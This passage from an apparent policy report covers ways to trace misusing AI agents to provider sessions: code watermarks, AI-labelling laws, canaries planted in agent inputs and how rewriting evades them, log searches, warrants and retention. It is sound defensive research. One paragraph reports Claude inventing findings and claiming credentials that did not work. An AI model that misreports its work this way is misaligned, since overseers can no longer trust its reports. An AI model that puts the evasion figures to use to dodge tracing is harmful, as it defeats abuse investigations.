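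The results are for individual bits. On one model, 88.5% of the bits in an 8-bit message were right before any edits. If errors were independent, the whole message would be right about 38% of the time, and a 39-bit message less than 1% of the time. The true rates for whole messages may be higher, because the method encodes bits in pairs and errors probably cluster. The robustness tests used the same kinds of edits as the training, so unfamiliar edits may do more damage.

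The watermark also made the models worse at programming. On a standard set of problems, one model's first-attempt success rate fell from 34.8% to 27.0% with this watermark, and to between 2.4% and 16.5% with the four older watermarks in the comparison. A company that sells a coding agent is unlikely to accept worse performance to make its code traceable.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses very short messages instead. Each organisation has its own decoding table, and the message identifies a contributor within that organisation. In one test with a 4-bit message, enough for 16 contributors, the method could watermark 361 of 760 programs. This could work for a small company tracing a leak, but a provider would need many more distinct messages.

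| Method | Message | Recovered from unedited code | Recovered after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Up to 20 bits | About 95% of messages | 51–96% with half the code removed |
| Ning and colleagues | 24 bits, half for correction | 87% of tasks on one model | Intact after 1,147 of 1,200 small edits |
| Choi and colleagues | 24 bits | 100% of messages | 0–1.6% after a strong model's rewrite |
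| Xu and colleagues | 8 bits | 80–89% of bits | 82–84% of bits after renaming everything, on two models |
| Nie and colleagues | 2–4 bits | Almost 100% of messages | Better than two older methods |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different programs, and some measured recovery by the bit and others by the whole message. When Xu and colleagues retested the method from *CodeIP* with an 8-bit message, it recovered 69–77% of the bits in unedited code. On one model, this fell to 52% after random changes to the code's structure, which is barely better than guessing.

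A watermark can also be in an agent's actions. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a secret key influences which of the permitted actions an agent takes at each step, and the pattern identifies the agent's owner. The agent's log already contains a visible 128-bit session identifier. The watermark could help settle whose agent produced a disputed log, but it leaves no mark on a web page the agent made.

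### What four laws require a mark to identify

The EU, China, California and India all have rules on marking AI-generated content. The rules differ in whether they cover text and whether they require an identifier.

| Law | In force | Covers text? | Mentions code? | Requires an identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| China's labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | 1 September 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, a content number in the file's metadata |
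| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No | No | Yes, where feasible and reasonable |
| India's 2026 amendment to its IT rules | 20 February 2026 | No | No | Yes, where technically feasible |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A watermark that identifies only the AI system can satisfy this. Edwards writes that the purpose is to alert people that text may be artificial, not to identify who wrote it. The article exempts AI that only helps with standard editing. It doesn't specify whether source code counts as text, though Anthropic's watermark applies to Claude Code anyway.

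The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the article. The Next Web reports that 82 organisations signed the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. In August, a developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Edwards argues that the tool doesn't put Anthropic in breach, since the code calls for companies to prepare for plausible attacks and follow the state of the art. That seems right, because no text watermark could meet a stricter standard.

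China's rules come closest to what an investigator needs. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. This number identifies the content, not the session, but a provider that stores the two together could use the number to find the session. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so text copied out of a file still loses the number.

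Chinese providers may also supply content without the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the content. In these cases the law requires a link to an account, but in the provider's records rather than in the artifact.

California's act covers images, video and audio from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a website. Providers must also offer a free detection tool that does not reveal personal data about the user. A random identifier that only the provider can connect to a session seems compatible with both the identifier requirement and the limit on revealing personal data. From 2027, large platforms must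 also avoid stripping such data from uploads, as far as technically feasible.

India's rules cover audio and visual material that looks real. Services that create it must add a visible or audible label and permanent metadata, with a unique identifier where technically feasible. The identifier is meant to show which service's computer system made or altered the material, so it need not distinguish one user from another. Services may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

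None of these laws requires a session identifier in the text or code of the fake login page. California and India would require an identifier in an AI-generated video of the bank's chief executive, but their laws don't cover a page of text. EU law covers the text but doesn't require an identifier. China's content number might be in the metadata of a text file from a Chinese provider, but it would be lost when the fraudster pasted the text into a new page.

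## Searching the provider's logs for a planted signal

An investigator plants a canary in what an agent reads, unlike a watermark, which is in what a model writes. The provider can then find the canary in its session logs. Chocron and colleagues worked out this procedure in detail and tested it on three kinds of agent.

### The four steps

Suppose an AI agent texts a bank's customers, pretending to be the bank's fraud department, and one customer, the victim, reports it. The bank's real fraud team then plants the canary and asks the provider to search its logs. Chocron and colleagues call the party in this role the authority. The police or a platform's abuse team could also be the authority, as long as the provider can verify who is asking. The other three parties are the agent, its operator and the provider.

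1. *Plant.* The fraud team takes over the customer's side of the chat and mentions a made-up case number, RMA-7T4Q19. It notes that the agent received the message at 14:02.
2. *Request.* The team doesn't know whose model the agent uses, so it sends the case number to every provider that takes part, with a short time window, such as 14:01 to 14:04. The window allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
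3. *Search.* Each provider looks for the case number in the text its models received from sessions active in that window.
4. *Return.* The provider lists any matching sessions, best match first. It can act on them itself or pass the list to the fraud team.

The provider runs the search internally, so the fraud team doesn't see other customers' sessions. The work depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log.

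Planting a signal is easy here because the agent answers messages. With an agent that breaks into computers or copies websites, the authority has to predict where it will go next, leave a canary there, and set up a trigger that records when something reads it. Hugging Face, for example, could have left a decoy file with a unique name for its intruders to open. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but nobody else comes under suspicion.

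This method requires the provider's cooperation but not the operator's. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider hosts the model, keeps logs that connect each call to a session and an account, searches them honestly, and doesn't tell the operator about the request. They also expect the provider to limit and record requests, since a stalker could use the search too.

### Exact strings

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a case number, a filename or a long random identifier, that the provider can find by ordinary text search. When nobody filtered the agent's input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had put into a web server's response.

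The string has to reach the model unchanged, but even an honest operator's software may alter or drop it. A voice agent's speech recognition can transcribe a code wrongly, and a web agent may summarise a page before the main model reads it. Simple text extraction kept almost all the visible strings the researchers charted. When a language model did the extraction, each of those strings still got through more than 60% of the time.

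An accidental match is very unlikely because the case number ends in six letters and digits, which allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Even if 100,000 other sessions in the window each contained a random code in the same format, the chance that any of them matched would be about 1 in 22,000. A standard random identifier (UUID) has about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> possible values, so the chance of an accidental match would be negligible.

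Chocron and colleagues recommend exact strings only for operators who aren't trying to avoid detection, such as a company with a misconfigured agent. For everyone else they propose a second kind of canary, which is harder to remove but much less distinctive.

### Canaries of meaning

A semantic canary is a property of the content rather than a particular string. It might be the caller's mood or a habit of speech in a conversation, or the purpose or layout of a web page. Rewording a message usually keeps these properties. The provider looks for them with a classifier, a program trained to judge whether a text has a given property. The classifier can run on the session's text or on the model's internal activity while it processed that text.

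A single property, such as an angry customer or a web page that is a shop, can't identify a session because many sessions share it. The authority therefore picks a secret set of *k* properties at random from a longer list and includes all of them in what the agent reads. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k* properties.

With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, the fraud team might write as a customer who is angry, apologises often, mentions a grandchild, asks for everything twice and complains about the weather. A session matches if the classifier finds at least three of these properties. The list for conversations had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. But many sets overlap, and an innocent conversation can easily contain three properties from one of them.

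The list of candidate properties can be public as long as the choice of which ones to plant stays secret. Chocron and colleagues checked 500 ordinary texts to find properties that were neither very rare nor very common, so that planted ones wouldn't stand out. They also preferred properties that matter to the agent's task, so that an operator who removes them makes the agent worse at it.

### Results in three settings

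For conversations, the researchers had a language model write 200,000 twelve-message exchanges about everyday matters and used about 180,000 of them to measure false matches. For web agents, they planted canaries in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and measured false matches on about 200,000 other pages. For hacking, they built an agent that attempted fifteen practice break-ins and measured false matches on 150 sessions without canaries.

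The table gives Chocron and colleagues' main results with five planted properties. The last two columns show detection after software rewrote the agent's input, first without access to the list of properties and then with it.

| Setting | Properties needed | Detected | False matches | Detected after rewriting | Detected after rewriting, list known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
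| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Detection works very well when nobody interferes, but interference reduced it by far the most in conversations, the setting closest to the fake fraud department. A canary of meaning is therefore not a reliable way to find a scammer who knows the list and tries to avoid detection.

The researchers also tested an operator who drops suspicious sessions altogether. This test used more planted properties and a stricter rule for a match. The operator would lose 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages and 42.7% of ordinary hacking sessions, which would be expensive for most businesses, including criminal ones.

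Rewriting also seems to make the hacking agent less effective. Its success rate fell from 39% to 17% with six planted properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven. But the figures are noisy. Without rewriting, the success rate was 46% with no canaries, 50% with three planted properties and 21% with five.

The hacking results come from very few sessions. With five properties there were only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means the search found 27 of them. One more false match among the 150 unmarked sessions would raise the false match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for this setting after seeing how the different options performed.

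Chocron and colleagues caution that the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and that the researchers didn't run a comparison with equal lengths. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any property, so some of the measured detection may be due to length. For the same reason, long innocent sessions may produce more false matches than the table shows.

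The web test also scored single pages, while a real web agent may read many pages within the window. Suppose a provider counts a session as a match if any one of its pages matches. At 10.6% per page, a session that reads ten unrelated pages would match by accident about two times in three.

### How many innocent sessions a search returns

A false match rate of 1.5% can still produce many false matches, because it applies to every innocent session in the window. The table shows what the provider's search would return if 100,000 sessions were active and one of them belonged to the agent.

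| Search | Innocent sessions returned | Chance that the right session is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Web, 4 of 5 | 10,600 | 96.9% |
| Hacking, 4 of 5 | 3,600 | 96.4% |
| Conversation, 3 of 5 | 1,500 | 96.4% |
| Conversation, 6 of 9 | 200 | 79.0% |
| Random exact string | Practically none | Near 100%, if the string reaches the model |

In the third row, the right session is one of about 1,500 matches. If the provider picked a match at random and suspended the account, it would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The stricter rule in the fourth row cuts the false match rate to 0.2%, but that still leaves 200 innocent sessions, and the search would miss the right session about one time in five. To return fewer than one innocent session on average, a search would need a false match rate below 0.001%.

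A provider with a billion sessions a day would start about 700,000 every minute, so a window with 100,000 sessions isn't an extreme assumption. For a small provider with 1,000 active sessions, the 1.5% rate would return only 15 unrelated sessions, which a few people could review in an afternoon.

Ranking sessions by how many properties they match helps only somewhat. In the web test, requiring all five properties lowered the false match rate to 2.0% and detection to 86.3%, so about 2,000 innocent sessions would still tie for first place.

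Planting a second, different set of properties later would help more, because the provider could ignore accounts that matched only once. If errors were independent, two rounds that each wrongly matched 1.5% of accounts would leave about 22 innocent accounts out of 100,000, and the right account would have about a 93% chance of matching both times.

The errors are probably not independent. In the hacking test, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session. If those findings were independent, only about 1% of unmarked sessions would have matched four of five planted properties, but 3.6% did. Some sessions have many of the listed properties, so they would tend to match again in the second round.

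The fraud team can narrow the list further with its own record of the chat, which shows when the customer's messages arrived and what the agent replied. A provider could look for a session with a model call shortly after each message, then compare the replies. Few of the 1,500 innocent sessions would pass the timing check.

A match on meaning therefore justifies looking at a session but not suspending its account. Chocron and colleagues similarly want the provider's abuse team or a legal process to review a match before anyone acts on it. It makes sense to plant a random exact string as well, even if the operator might remove it. If the string turns up in a log, the provider has one candidate to review instead of hundreds.

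### What an exact match leaves open

Finding the canary string in a log shows that the string reached that session, but not that the session did any harm. If the string is on a public web page, a search engine's agent may read it too. A member of the fraud team might also paste the suspicious chat into an AI assistant, and the search would then find the bank's own session. The team should keep the string private and give the provider a list of its own accounts.

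The account can also belong to another victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys while breaking into companies, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A canary planted by one of those organisations would have led to the company whose key the criminals had stolen. The provider could still have cancelled the key and told the company about the theft.

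The procedure works only while the agent is running and reading. The fake login page is not an agent, and the agent that built it may have stopped weeks ago. The fraud team could type an invented customer name into the page's form, which would help if an agent later sorted the stolen passwords. But if the page sends the passwords to a Telegram channel where a person reads them, the invented name never reaches a model.

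The agent also has to use a hosted model. This can be an open model, as long as a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI runs it and keeps logs. If the agent switches between providers, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh did, the authority has to ask all of them, and a provider that refuses may be the one with the match.

### Searching for the text of a finished page

When no agent is left to read a canary, the fraud team can ask providers to search their logs for the artifact's own text. Such a search is technically realistic even for very large logs. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool from the research institute Ai2 that finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. A provider with a billion sessions a day, averaging 4,600 tokens each, would produce that much text daily. Agent sessions are often much longer, so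 a provider would still want an approximate date to narrow the search.

The choice of text matters more than the speed of the search. Most of the forty words on the fake login page probably come from the bank's real one, so a search for them would find every session that handled the same wording, including those of the bank's own web developers. *InfiniSearch* (2026) gives an example from training data, in which part of an answer about psychological trauma matched a list of symptoms word for word, but the documents containing that list were about very different causes.

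Searching for something rare works better. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a tool that finds every matching passage, works out how common each passage's words are, and keeps only the rarest passages. It keeps ten passages for a 200-token text, which removes most stock phrases that match by chance.

The rarest string on the fake login page is probably the address that receives the stolen passwords. If the agent put that address into the code, the provider may need only one search to find the session. The address won't be in the log if the fraudster added it by hand afterwards.

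Even an unedited page can be hard to find if the provider searches for the whole file. Agents often write a file in pieces and then correct parts of it, so the finished page may not appear in one place in the log. The log may also store line breaks and quotation marks as codes. The provider should convert these codes back first and then search for short passages.

Small edits stop a search from matching only the passages they change. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes propaganda articles that were almost identical to ChatGPT's output but had the em-dashes removed. A search for a whole article would have failed, but a search for any sentence that originally had no dash would have worked. Minifying a web page similarly changes the code but normally leaves the visible text and web addresses intact.

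Text that has been rewritten more heavily has to be searched for by similarity. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that providers store everything their models write and compare suspicious texts with it. In smaller tests, this method found all unedited texts. With 15 million stored texts, it recognised 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, at a setting where 1% of human-written texts also matched.

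That 1% is much better than the 1.5% for canaries in conversations because it applies to each submitted text rather than to each session in the log. If the fraud team submitted 100 pages written by humans, about one would match a stored text. However, Krishna and colleagues counted any sufficiently similar stored text as a success. Such a match is enough to show that a model probably wrote the page, but finding the session also requires identifying the right stored text among similar ones.

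Short texts are a serious problem here too. When Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrased texts to 20 words, the search recognised fewer than a quarter of them. It worked well only on texts of about 50 words or more, so the forty words on the fake login page are slightly too few. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also cites a 75% drop in accuracy after five rounds of paraphrasing.

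Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would fill about five terabytes a month, so storage was not a major obstacle then. Agents now write far more, but providers already keep many of the logs for other reasons. How long they keep them and who can make them search depend partly on the law.

### Investigations that start from the sessions

Providers also find misuse without waiting for a victim's request. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected suspicious activity in Claude sessions in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected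 organisations.

Anthropic already had the sessions and had to find out what had happened outside its systems, as in the later review of its own tests. Its logs weren't fully reliable, because Claude had sometimes invented findings or claimed to have credentials that didn't work. A victim's records can show whether a break-in that Claude reported actually took place.

OpenAI has also started from ChatGPT sessions and searched the internet for exact matches to their output. A user associated with the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. None of those accounts had declared a connection to Rybar. Because the posts all differed, an outsider could hardly have traced them to one session from the text alone. OpenAI could not confirm how the posts got from ChatGPT to X, so it didn't establish that the user controlled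 the accounts.

Many investigations combine the two directions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company used a lead from WhatsApp to find a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI doesn't explain what the lead contained. A canary would give platforms a standard way to send such a lead, and would help most when the platform has little else that identifies the session.

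A provider's logs may contain only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website for a supposed research institute. ChatGPT users had written social media posts promoting the site, but OpenAI's models had not generated its articles. Of 36 articles sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A search of OpenAI's logs for the session that generated the articles would therefore have been correct to find none.

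OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports about online harassment campaigns. Investigators found posts that matched the reports, but OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated them. Searching OpenAI's logs for the posts' text would have missed this user, whose sessions contained descriptions of the campaigns rather than the posts themselves.

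Providers already investigate misuse on a fair scale. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as breaking its rules on hacking. The share of misuse it found is unknown, because nobody has a count of the accounts it missed.

Looking for suspicious activity in the provider's logs is also weakest when the operator has nothing to hide, which is when canaries work best. In Chocron and colleagues' example, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods a company with requests. The agent's activity may look ordinary in the logs, but the company can put a random string in its replies, and the operator is unlikely to remove it.

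## Privacy, log retention and court orders

A provider can suspend a misbehaving agent's account without telling anyone whose account it is. An outsider who wants the account holder's name usually needs a court order or a subpoena. A 2025 case shows how this can work when investigators have only text that a model wrote.

### The warrant for a ChatGPT account

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data (Brewster, 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) wanted to identify the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. According to heise's *Precedent*, HSI agents had been looking since 2019 for the person behind at least 15 such sites.

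The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and pasted some prompts and answers into their chat. These had nothing to do with the crimes. One prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

HSI asked OpenAI for the names, addresses and payment data linked to the account behind these texts, along with the user's other conversations. OpenAI supplied an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public. A false match was unlikely because, as Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the account had to contain one specific prompt and two specific, lengthy answers.

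But HSI didn't need the spreadsheet to identify its suspect. According to heise, the administrator had also told the undercover agent about undergoing medical examinations, living in Germany for seven years and having a father who served in Afghanistan. Those remarks led HSI to a man who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base.

In later cases, the investigators already knew whose account they wanted:

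- In January 2026 the FBI got a warrant for a harassment suspect's conversations with the chatbot Grok. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI received the prompts for about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling one the suspect knew.
- In April, Florida prosecutors cited a murder suspect's questions to ChatGPT about disposing of a body. Police had begun to suspect him, a roommate of one of the victims, soon after the disappearances, according to AM 920 The Answer's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2 Florida students used ChatGPT*.
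- In December, a US federal judge refused to keep the ChatGPT records of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter confidential. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) says OpenAI must release them with most redactions removed.

The chats in these cases were evidence of what a known person had done. None of the requests started from a session identifier in an artifact, so there is no public example yet of a court using one to find somebody.

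### What police and the bank would have to show

US police probably need a warrant to read a session. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, because courts have long treated what people type into websites that way. The HSI agent cited the same act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have reused a template meant for emails.

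Under the rules that OpenAI (2026) publishes for government requests, US agencies need a warrant for content but only a subpoena for other account data, including a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. So if police found a session identifier in the fake login page, they might get the account holder's name with a subpoena, but they would need a warrant to read the session.

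The bank can't get a warrant, but it can go to a civil court. OpenAI (2026) warns civil litigants that names, IP addresses, physical addresses and phone numbers may not be enough to find an account, and gives an email address as an example of what would help. The fraud team may not have a genuine email address for the page's author. A session identifier would be very useful here if OpenAI accepted it.

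Without an identifier or an account name, police have to ask who produced a certain text. This requires a reverse warrant, in which police start from evidence and look for a suspect. Pfefferkorn considers the HSI request narrow enough because it concerned one user, but warns that later requests may be broader. For example, a warrant for everyone who googled a street address could cover party guests and a pizza courier as well as an arsonist. Searching session logs for common wording carries the same risk of false matches.

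US courts haven't settled how far police can go with such searches. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google, so they needed a valid warrant. They had used a geofence warrant, which covers everyone who was near a place at a certain time. The Court left it to lower courts to decide whether that warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. A request that names one session avoids much of this problem, because the provider doesn't have to search other people's sessions.

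OpenAI receives few government requests for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the number is growing quickly. It received 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received 22 requests in the second half of 2025 and provided data in nine cases. Neither company reports how many requests began with a piece of text rather than a name or an email address.

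### How long the logs last

A session identifier is only as useful as the log it refers to, so even a genuine identifier may not help trace the session if the provider has deleted that log.

| Service | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal plans, training allowed | 5 years |
| Claude Code, personal plans, training refused | 30 days |
| Claude Code, Team, Enterprise and API | 30 days |
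| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days |
| Zero-retention API services | Prompts and answers not stored |

The figures for Claude Code date from spring 2026 and those for OpenAI from late 2025. Depending on one privacy setting, a provider can keep one person's logs for 30 days and another's for five years, even if both used the same agent on the same day. A business with a zero-retention agreement may leave no transcript with the provider, though its own computers may still have one.

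An identifier can sometimes lead to an account even without the transcript. When Claude Code starts, it sends Anthropic's analytics service the session ID, account ID and account email address. If Anthropic kept that record longer than the transcript, it could still identify the account used for the session, but it couldn't check whether the session had made the artifact.

### The preservation order in the New York Times case

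Courts can also make a provider keep logs it would have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*Order*, 2025).

The preservation order covered chats that users had deleted. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention (Willison, 2025). OpenAI couldn't preserve zero-retention prompts because it had never stored them.

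The two sides then agreed to end the preservation duty. Wang approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* describes another exception for flagged accounts. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the remaining data is from April to September 2025, and the company no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

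The dispute then turned to who could read the logs. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected to a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Most of the users who prompted those outputs presumably had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

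A promise to delete users' chats within 30 days holds only until a court orders otherwise. Investigators can't rely on such orders to preserve the logs they need. An order in an unrelated copyright case might have preserved the log behind a fake login page made in July 2025, but it would not have preserved the log for a page made that November.

### A request on day 45

Suppose the fraudster's agent builds the fake login page on day 0, and the page contains a genuine session identifier. Customers complain on day 40, and on day 45 the police send the provider a warrant with the correct identifier.

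| Situation | What the provider finds on day 45 |
|---|---|
| 30-day limit, no earlier request | No transcript, and an account only if a separate record links it to the identifier |
| 30-day limit, police asked for preservation on day 20 | The transcript |
| Five-year retention | The transcript, if the user hasn't deleted it |
| Zero retention | No transcript, whatever the day |

In the first row, the provider may still have the customer's name and payment details but no longer know which customer the identifier belongs to. The police then have to go back to the web host's records.

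The second row is the best outcome under a short limit. OpenAI will preserve data for up to 90 days when US law enforcement makes a valid request, and for up to another 90 if they ask again. A request on day 20 could keep the transcript until day 110, or day 200 with the extension. Preservation doesn't disclose anything to the police, so they can ask for it while still preparing the warrant. The bank can't make the request itself, so it should call the police as soon as it finds the page.

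Thirty days is often too short for tracing. The researchers who traced OpenAI's agents on DseWiki found the agents' messages in late August, about three months after the first ones and nearly two months after the last. If an ordinary customer with a 30-day retention limit had run those agents, every transcript would have been deleted by then.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Between March and July 2026, Claude Code could hide a marker in its requests to the model, in the line that gives the model today's date. Thereallo found the marker while inspecting the program for privacy reasons and described it in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

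Claude Code first checked whether the user had redirected its requests from Anthropic's usual address to another server. If so, it made up to two changes:

- If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.
- It chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes for the word "Today's". The choice showed whether the server's name matched a hidden list of domains, contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, did both or did neither.

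The marker had two possible date formats and four possible apostrophes, which allow eight combinations, or three bits. That is far too few to identify a session, and the marker was never meant to. It was also in the requests rather than in the code or web pages Claude produced, so it couldn't have helped anyone trace them.

Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said the marker began in March as an experiment to detect unauthorised resellers and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's output. According to *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), he also said Anthropic had since deployed stronger measures and had been planning to remove the marker for some time. Anthropic removed it in the 1 July release, the day after Thereallo's findings. If the experiment did start in March, it can't have been prompted by the US restriction on foreign access imposed on 12 June, which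 Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) suggests may have been the reason for the marker.

Thereallo accepts that Anthropic has a legitimate reason to detect resellers but objects to the secrecy. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a developer's computer, so developers need to trust it, and a hidden signal makes Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe. Thereallo would have preferred a documented data field. The marker was also easy to avoid by changing the server's name or the time zone, so it was most likely to catch developers with unusual but legitimate setups, such as a company's internal gateway.

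Secrecy had some benefit here, because resellers would have removed a documented field at once. But the marker stayed secret for only about three months, and Anthropic lost trust over it. Malwarebytes reports that Alibaba banned Claude Code. Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark and keeps only the key secret. A provider that wants to put session identifiers in artifacts would do better to follow that example, since developers can inspect the program and will probably find the identifiers anyway.

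### Identifiers that reveal less

A provider can make session identifiers much less intrusive. Suppose one session builds two websites for Dana. The provider could put a different random string in each site and keep a private table like this:

```
public string    session      file hash    delete after
EXAMPLE_R8F2     session_A    HASH_1       180 days
EXAMPLE_C41X     session_A    HASH_2       180 days
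```

A long random string contains no name, date or account number, so a stranger who finds it learns nothing about the user's identity. Unlike a shared link, the string can't be used to open the session. *Tons of Peoples' Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) reported that many users' chats were appearing in search results. But a random string still reveals that somebody used an AI tool, which is part of what developers with clients disliked about Claude-Session links. And anyone who steals the provider's table of strings and sessions can connect every string to its session.

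If each artifact gets a fresh string, strangers can't connect Dana's two sites by comparing strings. The fraud team also can't tell from the strings that five fake login pages came from one session, so it has to ask the provider. A shared analytics account, photograph or distinctive phrase may still link Dana's sites. And if Dana copies a file from one site to the other, its string goes with it.

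If a provider gives access to its logs only through legal process, an employer or a stalker can't get a name by filling in an abuse form. But this rule protects people only as well as the courts and the law do, and a subpoena may be enough to get a name. Legal process also takes time, so a log with a 30-day limit may be deleted before the papers arrive. The provider should therefore preserve the record as soon as it gets a credible report, and disclose it only when the law requires.

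The provider keeps a log of every lookup, recording who asked about which string, on what legal basis and what they received. An auditor can use it to find an employee who looked up an acquaintance, or a police force that keeps asking for too much. The log doesn't prevent a wrongful disclosure, and it is itself sensitive because it shows whom the police are investigating. Telling the user about the lookup also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they normally notify users about government requests, but the law can forbid it.

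The last two columns of the example table help when transcripts are kept only briefly. The provider could delete the transcripts after 30 days and keep only this table for 180 days, so it could still identify the account if a request arrived on day 45. The file hash would let the provider recognise Dana's own page without the transcript, but only if nobody had altered the page.

### Data protection law

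European data protection law doesn't treat random strings as anonymous when the provider can connect them to a person. The table would therefore contain personal data, and the provider would need a lawful reason to keep it and a time limit that fits that reason. Tracing abuse is a plausible reason to keep the table for a few months. The provider would find it much harder to justify keeping everyone's full session transcripts for years in case one turns out to matter.

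Users can also ask for deletion. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from around the world in 2024, about 98% of which OpenAI completed at least in part. If Dana asks for deletion, the provider can remove her rows from the table. The strings would stay on her websites but would no longer lead to her. But a fraudster can make the same request right after publishing a fake page, so the provider needs to wait a short time before deleting the rows and has to tell users about the delay.

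The marker in Claude Code may also have needed the user's consent, because the program read settings on the user's computer and sent a coded version of them to Anthropic. EU rules on electronic privacy often require consent before software reads information from someone's device. That Privacy Guy, a campaigner, accused Anthropic of breaking those rules with a different feature, which installed browser files without asking. That accusation is one person's view of the law and doesn't settle whether the marker was lawful.

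### Journalists, dissidents and client work

A session identifier poses the most risk to people who need to keep their work separate from their name. A journalist might use an agent to build an anonymous website about corruption. The session could contain interview notes, the names of sources and early drafts, so whoever gets the log may learn much more than who built the site. A consultant's session may contain a client's unreleased code that the consultant has promised to keep confidential.

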